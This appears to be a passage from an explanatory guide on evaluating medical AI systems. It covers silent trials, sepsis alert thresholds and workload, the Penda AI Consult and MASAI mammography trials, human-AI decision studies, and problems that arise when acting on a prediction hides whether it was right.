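An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance. One explanation is that version 1's scores reflected doctors' own suspicions, since antibiotics were among its inputs. But earlier scores are also based on less data. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUROC also fell between the last two rows, from 0.60 to 0.51. More than half of version 1's fall may therefore have been unrelated to doctors' suspicions. Either way, version 1 gave little help when it would have been most useful. Tom Valley, an intensive-care doctor who worked on the study, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used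 AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that it can be hard to know which infected patients can go home with antibiotics and which may need intensive care.

Version 2 did much better on a similar check. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters (hospital stays and emergency-department visits) at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four. The range was 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before staff had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test for signs of sepsis). Version 1 ran in the background on the same patients, and its AUROC was 0.65 to 0.84 for scores from before those patients met the definition of sepsis.

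### Running the system without showing its outputs

Tests on old records can miss problems that appear when a system runs on live data. In a silent trial, or shadow mode, the operator connects the system to its live data and stores the outputs without showing them to the people making decisions. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a trial can test data security, the choice of threshold and how the system fits into daily work, as well as accuracy.

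A silent trial in Toronto uncovered an unsuspected fault in a system that reads ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys and predicts which ones have an obstruction that will need surgery (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022, *The silent trial*). On images held back from the original collection, the system's AUROC was 0.90. The researchers then ran it on new patients for five months while the doctors, who could not see its predictions, treated them as usual. Its AUROC fell to 0.50 because it flagged all 523 kidneys as obstructed, although 387 were not.

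The new patients were younger, and the obstruction was more often on the right side, but adjusting for age and side made almost no difference. The main problem was that the system had been trained on JPEG images and was now receiving PNG images. Once the researchers converted the new images to JPEG, the AUROC rose to about 0.85. They had already tried several fixes on the same patients, so that figure was no longer a fair test. They retrained the system and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where the AUROC was about 0.91. A back-test on the original images could not have revealed the fault, because those images were all JPEGs.

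A silent trial can also record how long outputs take to arrive and how often data are missing. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, suggests counting how often the system receives data from types of patients it was not designed for. A rare but dangerous failure may still not occur during a trial lasting a few months.

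There is no standard way to run silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) identified 75 such trials among 891 articles published between 2015 and 2025. The large majority reported AUROC, positive predictive value or similar measures. Far fewer described checking the system's outputs against what clinicians on site had established, and those checks varied greatly in thoroughness. This gap is serious because an AUROC means little if the list of true cases used to calculate it is wrong.

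The trials also paid relatively little attention to the people who would use the systems. Kwong and colleagues were an exception. They timed the system, which took less than a minute per prediction, and asked families what they thought of using AI in their children's care. McCradden leads the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI), an international project developing guidance for silent trials. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), she says she would like silent trials to become a mandatory step in adopting medical AI.

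### Choosing what counts as a true case

Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States, ran version 2 silently at its nine hospitals from March to August 2024. It had trained the model on its own patients from January to May 2023, so no encounter appeared in both the training and test data. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) compared the stored scores from 198,494 encounters with three established definitions of sepsis. For each definition, the last column of the table uses the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity.

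| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public-health statistics | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

Every row used the same patients and scores. Someone who wanted to promote the model could quote the AUROC under SEP-1 or the positive predictive value under Sepsis-3, so the operator should choose a definition of sepsis before seeing the results.

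Definitions of sepsis can classify the same patient differently. Suppose a doctor orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics for a woman with a fever and failing kidneys, then stops the antibiotics the next day because the cause turns out to be a virus. She can count as a case under Sepsis-3, which needs only two doses of antibiotics, but not as an Adult Sepsis Event, which requires longer treatment. An alert about her would probably be useful if the hospital wanted it to get a doctor to her bedside quickly, but it would be a false alarm if the hospital wanted it to prompt antibiotics.

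Even a carefully chosen definition can miss cases. Wong, Currey and colleagues used Sepsis-3 and point out that it leaves out patients whose sepsis doctors never treated, who are the patients an alert could help most. Researchers regard a doctor's review of the full record as the best standard, but nobody can review 200,000 records. A hospital could instead have doctors review a random sample of records, including those of patients the system did not flag, without seeing the scores.

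The choice of patients also changes the results. About two-thirds of the encounters at Mass General Brigham involved emergency patients who went home the same day or soon after, most of whom were easy to recognise as low-risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC under the Sepsis-3 definition was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. A hospital that wants alerts for its wards would learn more from the lower figure.

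Dutta and colleagues also repeated the check for late scores. Removing scores generated after the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotics did not lower the AUROC under Sepsis-3, so they conclude that version 2 works about as well before doctors suspect sepsis. But removing scores generated after the first lactate test lowered that AUROC to 0.75, so some of the model's accuracy may still depend on doctors' suspicions.

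### Setting a threshold locally

For each of their four health systems, Wong, Currey and colleagues calculated the score at which version 2 would flag 60% of the patients with sepsis.

| Health system | Share of encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Score needed | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
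| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Michigan would have missed many patients who scored between 14 and 36 if it had used Emory's threshold of 37. With Michigan's threshold of 14, Emory would have caught more than 60% of its cases but sent many more false alerts. Epic suggests starting tests at a threshold of 25, according to Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. That is too high to catch 60% of cases at Michigan and lower than necessary to do so at the other three sites.

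Thresholds don't transfer well because the score is not a probability. As Dutta and colleagues note, a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. All four health systems had also tuned the model on their own past patients, so the same score came from a slightly different model in each place. The patients differed too, as Michigan and Oregon supplied data from large referral centres, where patients stay longer and sepsis tends to develop later, which makes it harder to predict. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but its positive predictive value was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common there.

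A hospital's routines can affect test results as much as its patients do. In the first hour, version 2 is unreliable unless the laboratory has already returned a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before the model could give a usable score. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the patients with sepsis. Catching 60% of the remaining 70% means the system would warn staff about only 42 of every 100 patients with sepsis. A hospital with a faster laboratory would exclude fewer patients.

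Wong, Currey and colleagues chose 60% to make the sites comparable, not as a recommendation. An operator can instead choose the score with the highest net benefit. At Mass General Brigham, the balanced threshold under Sepsis-3 was a score of 9. In every 1,000 encounters, the system would flag 24 of the 29 with sepsis and 188 without it. At that threshold, the system would be slightly better than no alerts for a hospital that accepts nine false flags per true case, but worse than no alerts for one that accepts only four.

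### Estimating the workload

That threshold would have flagged about 250 patients a day across the nine hospitals, of whom about 29 would develop sepsis. If a nurse needed ten minutes to check each flagged patient, the checks would take about 42 hours of nursing time a day. This estimate counts each patient once, but a score that changes every 15 minutes can cross the threshold many times for the same patient.

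Suppose a patient stays for three days and receives 288 scores. Twenty exceed the threshold, 16 on the first day and four in the hours before she develops sepsis at the end of the third day. An encounter-level analysis usually takes her highest score before the sepsis began and counts one success. A prediction-level analysis checks whether sepsis followed each score within a set time, such as 12 hours, so it counts four true alerts and 16 false ones.

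Tuttle and colleagues compared the two methods on 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine, a group of three Boston-area hospitals that was running version 2 silently. The AUROC was 0.86 at the encounter level and 0.62 at the prediction level, with six and 24 false alerts for each true one, respectively. The encounter-level results were better partly because that method ignored repeated alerts and partly because lengths of stay differed. Patients without sepsis typically left within five hours, which gave them little time to set off false alerts, while those with sepsis stayed for nearly a week. For patients with sepsis, the method counted only scores from the eight hours before sepsis began, so it ignored any earlier false alerts.

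The more useful method depends on how staff will respond to an alert. If an alert puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of her stay, it makes sense to ask whether she develops sepsis at any point during that stay. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that, by this measure, staff would check four to eight alerts for each one followed by sepsis. If an alert calls a doctor to the bedside, the next few hours matter more. If only sepsis within 12 hours counts, staff would check 21 to 35 alerts for each true one.

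Many hospitals mute repeated alerts for a few hours to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the prediction-level AUROC fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance. They think early false alerts caused later true ones to be muted. Tufts had not tuned the model to its own patients, so a tuned version might perform better. Still, a hospital that plans to mute alerts should include the muting in its silent trial.

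False flags do much less harm in some decisions. Seven hospital organisations in Greater Manchester, England, planned to use an AI system to move chest X-rays that might show lung cancer up the radiologists' queue. The system looks for 124 kinds of abnormality, and the hospitals had to choose which ones should make an X-ray urgent. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues ran it silently on 13,802 X-rays that family doctors had requested (*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, 2026). Waiting to find out which of these patients had cancer would have taken too long, so they measured sensitivity on old X-rays from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer.

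| Abnormalities treated as urgent | Cancers flagged | New X-rays moved up the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32 | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% |

The clinicians chose 32 abnormalities. Assuming that 1% of the new X-rays showed cancer, Bramley and colleagues estimated that going from 18 abnormalities to 32 would flag about seven more cancers and 1,490 more X-rays without cancer, or roughly 210 for each extra cancer. Going from 32 to 41 would flag only about two more cancers, with more than 1,100 extra X-rays flagged for each. Radiologists read every X-ray anyway, so a false flag mainly makes other patients wait longer. The old X-rays came only from patients whose original report had mentioned an abnormality, so the sensitivity figures don't cover cancers that radiologists had overlooked.

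### Deciding whether to go live

An operator can judge the results of a silent trial more honestly if it writes down its requirements before the trial starts, because after months of work on a system, people will be tempted to decide that whatever it achieved is good enough. A hospital might require the system to flag at least 60% of cases, with no more than five false flags for each true one and no ward where it does much worse.

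A system that falls short may still be usable in part of the hospital. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, so it might make sense to start alerts in the emergency department. The operator can also correct the system and run a second silent trial, as the Toronto researchers did.

Testing a replacement is harder when staff already rely on the existing system. The four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied were using version 1 for patient care and could not switch off its alerts to test version 2, so they made version 2 live and collected data from then on. Version 2's alerts may have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards a diagnosis under Sepsis-3, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. Sepsis did not become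 more common after the change, so the effect was probably small.

A true silent trial avoids this problem because nobody sees the alerts, so it also cannot show how people will respond to them. Staff might check all 250 flagged patients a day, or they might start ignoring the alerts within a week. They might give antibiotics to people who don't need them. Some alerts would concern patients a doctor was already treating.

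*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* reports outcomes at one health system after clinicians could see Epic's sepsis scores. In the first four months, 1.21% of inpatients died, compared with an expected 1.82% without the scores. Antibiotic use was also lower than expected, at 43.5% instead of 47.0%, even though false alerts could easily have raised it. The expected figures came from models of earlier patients, so other changes at the hospitals during those months could explain some of the improvement.

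## How do operators find out whether people decide better with the system?

The operator has to compare the decisions people make with and without the system, because a silent trial can't show how staff respond to its outputs. Even accurate advice may not improve those decisions. People can ignore it, or trust the system so much that they follow it even when it is wrong. The advice can also arrive too late or repeat what they already know.

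Many clinicians at first ignored or missed advice from an AI assistant at Penda Health, a group of primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship but are not doctors. The assistant, AI Consult, sends the clinical officer's notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. It shows a green tick if the model finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. In early 2025, Penda gave the assistant to about half its clinicians and ran it for the rest without showing them the alerts. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that at first the last alert was red in 35% to 40% of visits in both groups, so seeing the alerts had made little difference.

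Advice often came too late because some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, and because heavy use had slowed the system. Penda made the system faster, coached clinicians to write notes during the visit, and showed them how their record of resolving red alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits that ended with a red alert then fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others.

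### Comparing people, the system and both together

Suppose a doctor and an AI system each diagnose the same 100 patients. The doctor is right about 80 and the system about 85. Both are right about 70, only the doctor is right about ten, only the system is right about 15, and both are wrong about five. If the doctor then sees the system's answers and always chooses the correct diagnosis when either of them has it, she will get 95 right. If she always accepts the system's answer, she will get 85 right, and if she chooses between the two answers at random, she will get 82.5 right on average. To beat the system, she has to choose correctly in more than 15 of the 25 cases where only one of them is right.

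The operator therefore needs to know how well people and the system each do alone, and how well people do with the system. If the doctor gets 83 right with the system, it has helped her, but she has also rejected its correct answers more often than its wrong ones. A hospital that only compared her results with and without the system wouldn't notice this.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors who could use the language model GPT-4, doctors who could not, and GPT-4 alone. In late 2023, 50 US doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those with only their usual resources, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. One possible reason is that the researchers had refined their instructions to the model, while the doctors wrote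 their own. The model answered only six cases, three times each, so its advantage over doctors without it could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 30 percentage points. It also worked from tidy summaries of what other doctors had already found out from the patients.

Earlier experiments often had similar results. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, although they usually did better than people without AI, according to *The Human-AI Collaboration Paradox*, a summary of the study. Malone's business school, MIT Sloan, reports that the combination was most likely to succeed on tasks where people outperformed the AI. That makes sense, since someone good at a task is probably also good at noticing bad advice about it.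 As systems overtake people at more tasks, operators may therefore see more cases where the combination does worse than the system alone.

According to The Living Library, the experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of them tested systems older than today's language models. A newer study, described in the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, analyzed more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI models made from over 2,100 written cases. Pooling human and AI diagnoses gave more accurate results than using either alone, because people and models tended to make different mistakes. With pooling, the doctor doesn't have to work out when to trust the system. But the best results came from combining several people with several models, and a ward may have only one doctor at night.

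### Choosing a trial design

A fairly cheap way to make these comparisons is a crossover reader study, in which the same professionals judge cases with and without the system. Half of them might read 100 old X-rays unaided in March and again with the system in May, while the other half do the reverse. Operators compare each reader's results with the system to her own results without it, so a small number of readers can be enough. The two-month gap helps readers forget the cases, and reversing the order for half of them stops practice from favouring either condition.

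Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, asked eight sleep specialists to mark brief disturbances in recordings of patients' sleep. The specialists worked by hand, with AI suggestions, and with suggestions plus explanations. They did significantly better with AI when scored against the clinical standard used to train it. That training biases the comparison in the AI's favour, so the researchers also built a second standard from the combined judgement of several experts. Explanations helped most when specialists used them to check work they had already done, though this took more time.

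Reader studies have other weaknesses. No patient depends on the answers, the readers know that researchers are testing them, and the cases often include far more disease than everyday work does. A trial in live work avoids these problems. In the simplest kind, randomised by case, a computer decides at random for each new patient whether the clinician will see the system's advice. The two groups of patients should then be similar, and the same clinicians treat both.

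However, clinicians may apply what they learn from the advice to patients in the group without it. Penda's clinicians seem to have learned from AI Consult. Among those who could see its alerts, the share of visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35% during the study, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. Suppose a clinician makes mistakes in 40 of every 100 visits, and an assistant reduces this to 30. If she learns to avoid five of those ten mistakes without a prompt, she will make only 35 in visits without the assistant. A trial randomised by case would then compare 30 mistakes with 35 and miss half the benefit. If she instead starts to rely on the assistant and checks less carefully without it, she might make 45 mistakes in those visits, and the trial would exaggerate the benefit.

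Randomising clinicians solves this problem because each of them works either always with the assistant or always without it. The drawback is that patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ measures how alike one clinician's patients are, from 0 for no more alike than anyone else's to 1 for identical. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised clinicians in a later trial of AI Consult. They planned for 9,000 patients, about 90 per clinician, and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a ρ of 0.0056. The 9,000 patients would then provide as much information as 6,000 unrelated ones.

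Clinicians in the same building still learn from one another. In a survey after Penda's first study, one clinician described a "ripple effect" on the notes of colleagues who did not have AI Consult. Randomising whole clinics would prevent most of this, but Penda has only 16. With the same ρ, 9,000 patients in 16 clinics would provide only as much information as about 2,200 unrelated patients. Penda's clinics also serve different kinds of patients, so two groups of eight clinics could differ considerably by chance.

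In a staggered roll-out, every clinic eventually gets the system, but a random draw decides when. This suits an operator that can't train everyone at once, but other changes over time can look like effects of the system. Suppose four clinics adopt a system that has no effect, one clinic each month from February to May. Clinicians make mistakes in 20% of visits from January to March, and in 30% in April and May, when flu makes the clinics busier. Averaged over all the clinics and months, the error rate is 21% without the system and 27% with it, because most of the use falls in the flu season. Comparing clinics only within the same month removes this false effect, but the January and May data then can't help, because no clinic has the system in January and every clinic has it in May.

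People also need time to get used to a system. In Penda's first month with AI Consult, clinicians who had it made 4% fewer treatment errors than those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Over the next seven weeks, after the improvements and coaching, they made 13% fewer errors than those without it. A trial that ends too soon, or counts the first weeks along with the rest, can underestimate the lasting benefit.

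### A mammography trial with 106,000 women

In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), researchers randomly assigned each of 105,934 women at four Swedish screening sites to one of two procedures between April 2021 and December 2022. In the usual procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the other, AI-supported procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. A commercial system called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score. After their own reading, they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas if the score was 8 or more.

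The radiologists made the final decisions. Their instructions were to recall every woman in roughly the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled fewer than four in ten of these women.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the main result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The figures for cancers found, false positives and readings come from Hernström and colleagues.

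| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| False positives (women recalled who did not have cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI while doing 44% fewer readings, and the number of false positives hardly changed. But some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have made the woman ill, and finding them leads to treatment she did not need. Finding them also raises sensitivity, which here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings).

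Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Radiologists overlooked some of them, and others grew quickly after the mammogram. They were a good choice for the trial's main measure because they tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening, and a system cannot reduce their number by finding harmless cancers. The rates in the table correspond to about 82 women with interval cancers in the group screened with AI and 93 in the group screened without it. Most of the rise in sensitivity came from the extra cancers found at screening. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity with AI would still have been 78%.

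Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Radiologists might otherwise have found many of the remaining 65 at the next screening, in which case the women benefit from earlier treatment. Some might never have caused harm. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones, and each group had only three of the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which is reassuring. Fewer cancers in the AI group at the next round would be better evidence of earlier detection.

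Since AI replaced nearly half the readings, the researchers mainly wanted to know whether interval cancers would increase. They had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, which would have meant about 19 more women with interval cancers in a group of this size. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported screening met the researchers' criterion because even the upper end of that range was below 20%.

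The range also includes no difference, so MASAI did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) overstates the result when it says that AI "achieved a 12% reduction". In absolute terms, the plausible range was from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more interval cancers per 1,000 women, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. A screening programme that is short of radiologists has a strong reason to adopt the procedure on this evidence, but the reason is weaker for one that has plenty of them and only wants fewer interval cancers.

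The same 16 radiologists read mammograms for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read. If they learned to notice subtle tumours from the AI's marks, they may have found more cancers without it too, and the trial would underestimate the benefit, but it would overestimate the benefit if they became less careful when reading without the AI. The increase in cancers found was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial, which Hernström and colleagues think could reflect radiologists getting used to the AI.

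MASAI tested the risk scores, the marks and the reduced number of readings together, so it can't show how much each contributed. No group relied on AI alone, so the trial also can't show what the radiologists added. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain that the trial covered only one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and did not measure long-term outcomes.

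### Fewer mistakes or healthier patients

Penda and OpenAI measured the quality of decisions more directly by recruiting 108 doctors to grade the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. After the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. About 49 in every 100 of their visits had a treatment error, compared with 57 for clinicians without it. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had AI Consult were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. But that difference could be due to chance, and only about four in ten patients answered.

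Grades depend less on luck than outcomes do, but these doctors saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write longer ones. Some of the improvement in grades may therefore reflect better notes rather than better care. When two doctors graded the same visit, they agreed only slightly more often than chance about whether the clinician had made an error. Random disagreement mostly makes a real difference harder to detect, but a shared preference for detailed notes could create a false one. OpenAI also paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

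Agweyu and colleagues then ran their randomised trial with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients at all 16 Penda clinics. OpenAI provided computing credits and technical guidance for developing AI Consult but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher.

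The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, perhaps because some clinics supplied a larger share of one group than of the other. For example, one clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group. If treatment failed more often among that clinic's patients, they would have made AI Consult look worse in the raw figures.

As in the first study, the notes were better with AI Consult. A panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits and was more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the assistant. Patients didn't clearly do better, but the trial may have been too small to show a benefit. Its designers had planned to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. The adjusted result was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more, which makes a large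 benefit unlikely but a small one possible. Detecting modest changes in deaths and hospital stays would have required more than 100,000 patients.

Clinicians also made limited use of the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 wholly or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 cases and partly followed it in 573. The trial offered no extra incentives to use AI Consult, unlike Penda's earlier roll-out. It began four days after that roll-out ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group may already have learned from AI Consult.

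Another possible explanation is that better decisions often make no difference within two weeks, because most patients in primary care recover anyway. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, heard a whoosh in a baby's chest and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She credits AI Consult and says she would have missed it on any other day. Such a defect might not have caused obvious trouble within 14 days, so the trial could have counted a missed diagnosis as a success. Her story is a good reason to follow patients for longer, but it can't show how often the assistant makes such a difference.

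Patients' behavior after a visit can also be misleading. In the first study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines went elsewhere for care, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were responding to whether they got the medicines they felt they needed. An operator that used return visits or satisfaction as its only measure could reward needless antibiotics. It makes more sense to have independent experts grade a sample of decisions, and to check separately whether patients' health improves.

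### How well paid online experiments represent professionals

Trials with professionals are expensive, so many researchers recruit members of the public through websites that pay people for short tasks. A participant might read a description of a defendant or a loan applicant, see an AI system's prediction and make a decision. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 such studies. In 47, the researchers reported paying a fixed amount plus a bonus. Others paid only a fixed amount, such as $2.50. Someone who earns $2.50 whatever she answers has a reason to accept the system's suggestion and move on. Kaur and colleagues warn that participants' main motivation can become the pay rather than the stakes of the decision.

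Bonuses for correct answers can encourage online participants to take more care, but they don't give them a professional's knowledge. A nurse may overrule an alert because she can see that the patient looks well, while an online participant has only what is on the screen. The nurse also has other patients waiting and may have to explain a mistake to a family. These differences could make professionals more or less likely to follow the system, so an operator can't simply adjust the results up or down.

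Online experiments are still useful for early design questions, such as whether people understand "30%" better than "high risk". They are less suitable for predicting how much a system will improve decisions at work. Kraft and colleagues cite reviews in which only about 5% of evaluations of AI explanations involved real users doing their real tasks. Short experiments, even with professionals, can miss changes in how participants use a system, like those at Penda.

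## What if acting on a prediction hides whether it was right?

Comparing a system's predictions with what happened afterwards is faster and cheaper than running trials like those in Kenya and Sweden, but it can fail when people act on a prediction in ways that affect the outcome. Rain forecasts can be checked this way because taking an umbrella doesn't change the weather. But a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, and a doctor who treats a patient early may prevent the deterioration that the system predicted.

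### Outcomes that nobody sees

Researchers use the term "selective labels" when records contain the outcome only for people who received a particular decision. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering this problem as a student, when he advised a company that made very small loans. The company could check whether borrowers repaid if loan officers had approved applications that the system would have refused, but it had no repayments to check if they had refused applications that the system would have approved. It could therefore test whether it should be stricter, but not whether it could safely lend to more people.

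Suppose a bank's officers approve 600 of 1,000 loan applicants, and 60 of those borrowers (10%) default. A new system would approve 550 of the same borrowers, 40 of whom defaulted, and 100 applicants whom the officers refused. Its default rate on loans with known outcomes is about 7%, which looks better than the officers' 10%. But its overall rate would be about 22% if all of those 100 applicants would have defaulted, and about 6% if none would have.

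Medicine has the same problem. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) discusses systems that look for structural heart disease in electrocardiograms. Electrocardiograms are cheap and common, but only an echocardiogram, a more expensive ultrasound scan, can confirm the disease, so the records contain a diagnosis only for patients whom a doctor sent for the scan. A positive predictive value measured on those patients may not hold for everyone who has an electrocardiogram.

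Banks sometimes estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid by looking at accepted applicants with similar records, which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) calls "reject inference". This assumes that people with the same records are equally likely to repay, whatever the officer decided. But an officer who refused someone because of a worrying answer in an interview may have known something that the records lack. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that banks can't adjust for information that nobody recorded. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail even without such hidden information. For example, if officers refuse everyone with a recent bankruptcy, the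 bank has no similar borrowers to learn from.

Retraining a system on newer records can make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple mathematical example in which every accepted case turns out well. Each retraining then favours the most extreme model allowed, because the data never include a refused case that could correct it.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

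In another invented example, a ward system flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Sixty of the 100 would get worse without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent half of those 60 cases.

| | If nobody had acted | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, got worse | 60 | 30 |
| Flagged, did not get worse | 40 | 70 |
| Not flagged, got worse | 20 | 20 |
| Not flagged, did not get worse | 880 | 880 |
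| Positive predictive value | 60% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 60% |

The warning was right for 60% of the flagged patients, but the observed positive predictive value is only 30%. A better treatment would make the system look even worse, and one that prevented all 60 cases would make every alert look false. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports simulations of this effect in which the system's real accuracy never changed. When alerts raised the share of patients receiving treatment by 16 percentage points, the relative error was about 65% for the observed positive predictive value and about 40% for the observed sensitivity.

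If the hospital knew that early treatment had prevented 30 cases, it could add them back to the 30 it observed. Ansari and colleagues propose estimating that number from how many more patients staff treat because of the system and how much the treatment helps them. The method recovered the true figures in their simulations, but it needs a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect. They also note that the share of unflagged patients who stay well, 98% here, needs no correction as long as the system influences doctors only through its alerts. It would need correction if nurses started checking unflagged patients less often.

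If the hospital retrained the system on these records and the 100 flagged patients had similar signs, the new version would estimate such patients' risk at 30%. A hospital that acts only above 40% would then get no alerts for the next 100 patients like them. Nobody would treat them early, and 60 would get worse instead of 30. After another retraining, the estimate would return to 60% and the alerts would resume. A hospital with a 10% threshold would keep treating these patients, but if beds were short, it might put them behind others whose true risk was only 35%.

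Giving the system data on who received treatment doesn't necessarily solve this. Doctors tend to treat sicker patients, so the system may learn that treatment is a sign of danger. Ansari and colleagues warn that this can widen the gap between its predictions and the recorded outcomes.

Scotland's health service faced the retraining problem with a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* explains that family doctors could already see version 3 of the score when its developers were preparing to introduce version 4. A doctor might have kept a high-risk patient out of hospital by acting on version 3. Version 4, trained on that patient's records, could then underestimate the risk for similar patients, which would give doctors less reason to help them.

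### Predictions that come true because people act on them

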